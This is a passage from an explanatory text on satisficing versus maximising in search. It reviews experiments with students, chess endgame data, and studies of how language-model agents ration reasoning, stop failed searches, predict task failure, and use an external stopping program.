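Even a full record of the search may not show whether an agent is maximising or satisficing, because a maximiser that faces a cost for each draw can stop at the same level as a satisficer. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the cost or the rewards and check whether the stopping level moves to the new optimum calculated for a maximiser.

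### An experiment with interim choices

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) paid students to choose among amounts of money. Each amount was tedious to work out because it was written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. Each screen showed 10, 20 or 40 amounts. They averaged about $4, and about one in 40 was above $15.

In an ordinary version with no time limit, the students missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds and gave up $3.12 a round on average. With 40 options and seven operations in each, they missed it 65% of the time.

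The main version recorded interim choices. Students could change their selection as often as they liked over two minutes. The computer then picked a random moment, and only the selection at that moment counted. Since students didn't know the moment in advance, they did best by always selecting the best option they had found so far. The experiment included 76 students and 1,066 rounds.

If people evaluate options one at a time and remember the best so far, every change of selection should be an improvement. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, had worked out the theory of data on such changes, including the case where search stops at a threshold. For almost 70% of the 76 students, more than 90% of changes were improvements. The changes made by 68 of the students fitted the pattern better than those of 95% of simulated students who switched at random.

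This result also counts against a rival explanation, in which people look at every option but make arithmetic mistakes. Such people would often switch from a better option to a worse one. When Caplin and colleagues fitted that model to the data, the fit required very large errors, and the model still predicted better choices than the students made from large sets of difficult sums.

Most students stopped early if, and only if, they had found an option above a certain value. The estimated stopping levels, in dollars, were:

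| Operations in each sum | 10 options | 20 options | 40 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 9.54 | 11.18 | 15.54 |
| Seven | 6.36 | 9.95 | 10.84 |

Harder sums go with lower levels, as they should if each sum takes more effort. (The introduction to a preprint of the paper describes the levels as rising with complexity, but the estimates fall.)

The effect of the number of options is harder to explain as maximising, because Pandora's rule gives the same reservation value to 40 identical boxes as to 10. In an ordinary choice, stopping at $9.54 with 10 options would be optimal if working out another sum cost about 36 cents of that round's prize, and stopping at $15.54 with 40 options would be optimal if it cost about 8 cents. But the sums were equally hard. The students may instead have aimed for close to the best prize they thought likely to be on the screen. The best of 10 options averages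 about $11.70 and the best of 40 about $17.10, so for the easier sums the students' stopping levels were 81% and 91% of the expected best.

In one version of the experiment, the computer picked the moment at which a student's choice counted. An option found late in the two minutes was then less likely to count, so a maximiser should have become less choosy as time passed. In the ordinary version, where only the final choice counted, a maximiser's standard for stopping should have stayed the same. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that students' standards fell over time in either version, though there was some evidence that they were lower overall when the computer picked the moment. The researchers suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, which was Simon's original proposal.

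The order of search affected the results, as expected of satisficers. Some students read down from the top of the screen and did badly when the good options were at the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked participants' eyes as they chose under time pressure and found that their choices were similarly biased towards the parts of the display they looked at most. Participants were good at picking the best item among those they had seen. Their stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing, so not all the evidence favours a pure threshold.

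### Millions of chess endgames

Chess endgames are one of the few settings outside the laboratory where researchers know what each option is worth. Computers have solved virtually every position with six or fewer pieces, so researchers can tell whether each legal move wins, draws or loses if both sides play perfectly afterwards.

Salant and Spenkuch (2026), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, use this to test a prediction that can be checked without a record of the search. In their model, a player sees the value of each move with some error, which is larger for more complex moves. A satisficer examines moves in random order and plays the first that seems good enough. If none does, it plays the last one it examined. A maximiser examines some set of moves and plays the one that seems best.

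Suppose a position has three winning moves, each worth 1, and the player judges all three correctly. Both kinds of player choose each move a third of the time. Now let the third move become so complex that it looks like 0 half the time and like 2 the other half. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the choices change as follows:

| | Chooses the complex move | Chooses each simple move |
|---|---|---|
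| Satisficer | 17% | 42% |
| Maximiser | 50% | 25% |

Overrating the complex move doesn't change the satisficer's choice, since it would have accepted the move anyway, but if it underrates the move, it goes on to consider another. The maximiser plays the complex move whenever it overrates it. Salant and Spenkuch prove more generally that if one winning move becomes more complex, a satisficer chooses the other winning moves more often, and a maximiser chooses them less often.

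They measured complexity by depth and width. Depth is the number of moves to checkmate if the winner plays as fast as possible and the loser resists as long as possible. Width is the number of replies the opponent has right after the move. To check these measures, they showed nearly 4,000 online players 25 positions each, with one move highlighted, and asked whether that move won, drew or lost. Accuracy fell as depth and width rose.

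The main data come from Lichess, a free chess site, and cover about 227 million decisions by about 237,000 experienced players. On average, about 15 of the 21 legal moves were winning. Players failed to choose a winning move 6% of the time, roughly a quarter of the rate for random play. They went on to win 31% of games after such a mistake, compared with 74% after a winning move.

When a winning move was one standard deviation deeper (about 18 moves), players were 13.9 percentage points less likely to choose it. They were also slightly more likely to choose a losing move if it was complex. The decisive evidence for satisficing over maximising is that each extra move of depth in one winning move raised the chance that the player chose a different winning move by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect had the same direction in positions with ten or fewer legal moves and in games with long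 time limits. Salant and Spenkuch could reject maximising for more than 80% of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand decisions in the sample.

A maximiser who prefers quick wins would avoid deep moves even if they were no harder to judge. At a given depth, the same maximiser would favour wider moves, which lead to slightly quicker wins because the loser has more ways to go wrong. Salant and Spenkuch compared moves of equal depth and found that players avoided the wider ones, which a preference for quick wins doesn't explain.

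The test rules out a player who picks some moves to examine without regard to their complexity and then plays the one that seems best, but not a player who weighs the effort of examining a complex move against the likely benefit and skips it when another move will do. The median decision took one second, so skipping complex moves may well be the best policy. The results are strong evidence that people stop before comparing every move, but they don't show whether people stop at the right point.

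NBER's *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess* (2022), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that players made no more mistakes when they had more legal moves, as long as the shares of winning, drawing and losing moves stayed the same. This fits the running example, in which the length of a satisficer's search depends on the share of offers that are good enough.

### Language models dividing their effort

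Language models can write out their reasoning, so researchers can see where a model stopped and what it had considered before stopping. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue that models learn to use computation sensibly even when their training doesn't penalise its use. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models puzzles in which two of several variables determined an output. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables. As the number of variables grew, they shifted towards using each observation to rule out many pairs at once, and their answers got longer.

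The change of method is interesting, but the longer answers are weak evidence about stopping because a larger puzzle takes more steps to write out by either method. A better test would divide a limited amount of computation among several problems, as with the objects on Dean and Boddy's conveyor belt.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set such a test as an exam in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. A model sees 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions at once, with the points for each, and has a fixed number of tokens for all its reasoning. It can take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. The exam is a knapsack problem in which the weights are the tokens each question needs, which the model has to guess.

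Fan and colleagues tested seven models: five open ones with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the tokens a model spent on a question and three features of the question. The averages were:

| Tokens spent, compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
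| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the exam in the order given, used many of their tokens on the early questions and ran out before the end. The five open models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached 23% of the questions in the long exams. The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how much effort any of the models put into it.

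Fan and colleagues also tested whether the models worked on the questions that offered the most points per token. They estimated this ratio by having each model attempt every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. In exams of ten questions, the ones a model worked on overlapped with the ones with the highest ratios by 59%, exactly what picking at random would give. Each model used about a third of its tokens on questions it got wrong even with the larger allowance.

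When the prompt asked the models to plan their budget, the open models covered 54% of the long exams instead of 40%, but they spread their effort more evenly without directing it towards the valuable questions. On the long exams, all seven models scored higher, by 5 points on average, when each question had a separate prompt and an equal share of the tokens than when the questions shared a budget. On the short exams, the shared budget did slightly better. Separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with one another, so poor rationing does not account for all of the 5 points.

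Working straight through the questions was close to the best policy when the easiest ones came first and carried the most points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still followed the order when the same questions appeared with the hardest first, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points. These models lack a rule for giving up on a question, which both a satisficer and a maximiser would need in this task.

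### Searching on after a tool has failed

A model may search for too long because it doesn't recognise that its search is failing, or because it recognises this and doesn't act on it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. An agent has to answer a question that requires two facts, using a search tool and at most eight actions. In some runs the tool silently fails and returns paragraphs about something else. The tool may recover after one, two or three failures, or not at all.

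After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The original run continued without the question, so asking couldn't change what the agent did there.

The seven agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time wherever the researchers recorded their judgements. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven went on to answer in at most 7% of cases and otherwise kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them unprompted. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right from memory.

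An agent might stop searching in response to the evidence, or only because of the number of steps it has taken. To distinguish the two, Zhang and colleagues compare runs at the same step. For example, two agents may each have seen four results, the latest of them useless, but one has seen only useless results while the other saw a useful one earlier. If agents stop because bad results have accumulated, the first should stop more often than the second. If they respond only to the number of steps, both should stop equally often.

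The four open models not specially trained for search, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, all stopped *less* often in the first case. That could be reasonable, since an agent with one useful result has more to answer from. A separate analysis of the three smaller models allowed for this and found that each further useless result lowered their chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points, so useless results had essentially no tendency to make them stop.

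The agents may not have known that actions were limited or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Telling them both facts made the smaller models answer, but usually with their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16 actions, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and were no more successful.

Waiting for the deadline can be the right choice. In the running example, an agent with nine free draws should take all nine. Waiting becomes a mistake when each action carries a penalty, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that set a penalty of 0.05 per search and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The smaller models still waited for the deadline. Whether Qwen3-32B stopped depended somewhat on the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, but whether it stopped depended little on what it had found.

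The most effective change took the decision away from the agent. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, the surrounding program removed every action except answering. Success rates, averaged over six patterns of failure and recovery, were:

| Model | No help | Told the limit | Forced to answer after five useless results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 33% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 31% | 33% |
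| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 58% | 57% |

Telling the models the limit raised success about as much as the forced rule did, and more for Qwen2.5-7B, whose main fault was answering too soon. So we can't tell from the success rate whether an agent stopped for a good reason. The difference appears when the limit changes, because the forced rule still stops the search at the same point. Writing the same rule into the prompt worked much less well. Two of the four models followed it, and only partly.

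A model that reasons at length may stop searching too early. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool never recovered from failing, compared with 11% with the mode off. But it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest success rate of the seven and the only unprompted stopping that partly followed the evidence. It still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the forced rule would have triggered. The rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51% when a tool failed permanently, but the gain across all six patterns was about 2 points and could have been due to chance.

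Zhang and colleagues tuned the number five for tools that recover within three failures or not at all. It isn't a general recommendation, because it would not work for a tool that recovered after six. The more general finding is that an agent can describe its evidence accurately and still fail to act on it.

### Foreseeing failure

An agent on a long task could save more by recognising early that it won't finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that required searching, repairing real software, and running a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks.

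The researchers recorded each agent working without a limit. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model either to give a range for how much more it would spend or to declare the task impossible within the budget. The ranges were too low more often than too high for every model on every task. In runs that ended in failure, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had gone. They mostly recognised the failure only in the last fifth.

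Models that performed better on a task weren't necessarily better at predicting its cost. Opus had the highest success rate on the search questions, at 76%, but its predicted ranges contained the actual cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Sonnet.

Late warnings can still be worth acting on. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if a program ended each run as soon as the model declared it impossible:

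| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of moments in successful runs at which the model wrongly labeled the task impossible. Stopping on these alarms would have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the value of a finished task. If a finished task is worth a hundred times what a typical failed run costs, losing even 2% of tasks cancels out the money saved by stopping early.

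The savings came mainly from the warehouse and the software repairs, and were close to zero for the search questions, where runs ended too quickly for a warning to help. The figures also exclude the tokens used to ask the model for an estimate at every turn. A working system would use those tokens too, so it might do better to ask only occasionally.

Part of the problem seems easy to fix. Training on examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% in predicting whether it would finish the box-pushing puzzle. Predicting the amount was much harder, and even after further training, the model's ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time.

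### Leaving the decision to another program

If a model is poor at deciding when to stop, a separate program can decide for it, as the rule described earlier does for sampling answers. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) presents one such program, StreamStop, for agents that reason before each action. A small language model reads the agent's reasoning as it appears, and after every 16 tokens a trained component decides whether the agent may continue. When StreamStop ends the reasoning, the agent has to act on what it has written so far.

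To train the component, Oh and Lee recorded agents reasoning in full and noted the action each one took. They then cut the reasoning off at every 16-token mark and checked whether the agent would already have taken the same action. The reward for stopping at the tth mark is γᵗ if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't, where γ is slightly less than 1. At γ = 0.99, reasoning for another 160 tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a match from, say, 80% to more than 88%. StreamStop therefore maximises a reward that shrinks as the agent reasons for longer, rather than using an aspiration level.

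They tested it on finding and buying products in a simulated online shop and on carrying out simple science experiments in a text game. At γ = 0.99 the results were:

| Task and model | Success with full reasoning | Success with StreamStop | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 42.8% | 42% |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano | 34.5% | 36.3% | 39% |
| Science, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1% | 49.2% | 52% |
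| Science, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1% | 46.1% | 18% |

Most of the differences in success are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The Gemini test used a written plan in place of the model's own reasoning, which its developer doesn't reveal.

Cutting off all reasoning at the same length would also save tokens, so a fixed limit is the more demanding comparison for StreamStop, which responds to the content of the reasoning. StreamStop did clearly better in the shopping task with Qwen3.8, where a fixed limit that used about as many tokens gave a success rate of 39.0%, almost 4 points lower than StreamStop's. In the science task with the same model, a fixed limit gave a success rate of 50.1%, at least as high as StreamStop's, and used little more than half as many tokens.

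StreamStop also evaluates an early action only by whether it matches the one the agent would have taken later. Oh and Lee trained it on successful runs to reduce the risk of copying mistakes, but a successful run can include poor actions. When the agent's full reasoning leads to the wrong action, StreamStop learns to reach the same action with fewer tokens.
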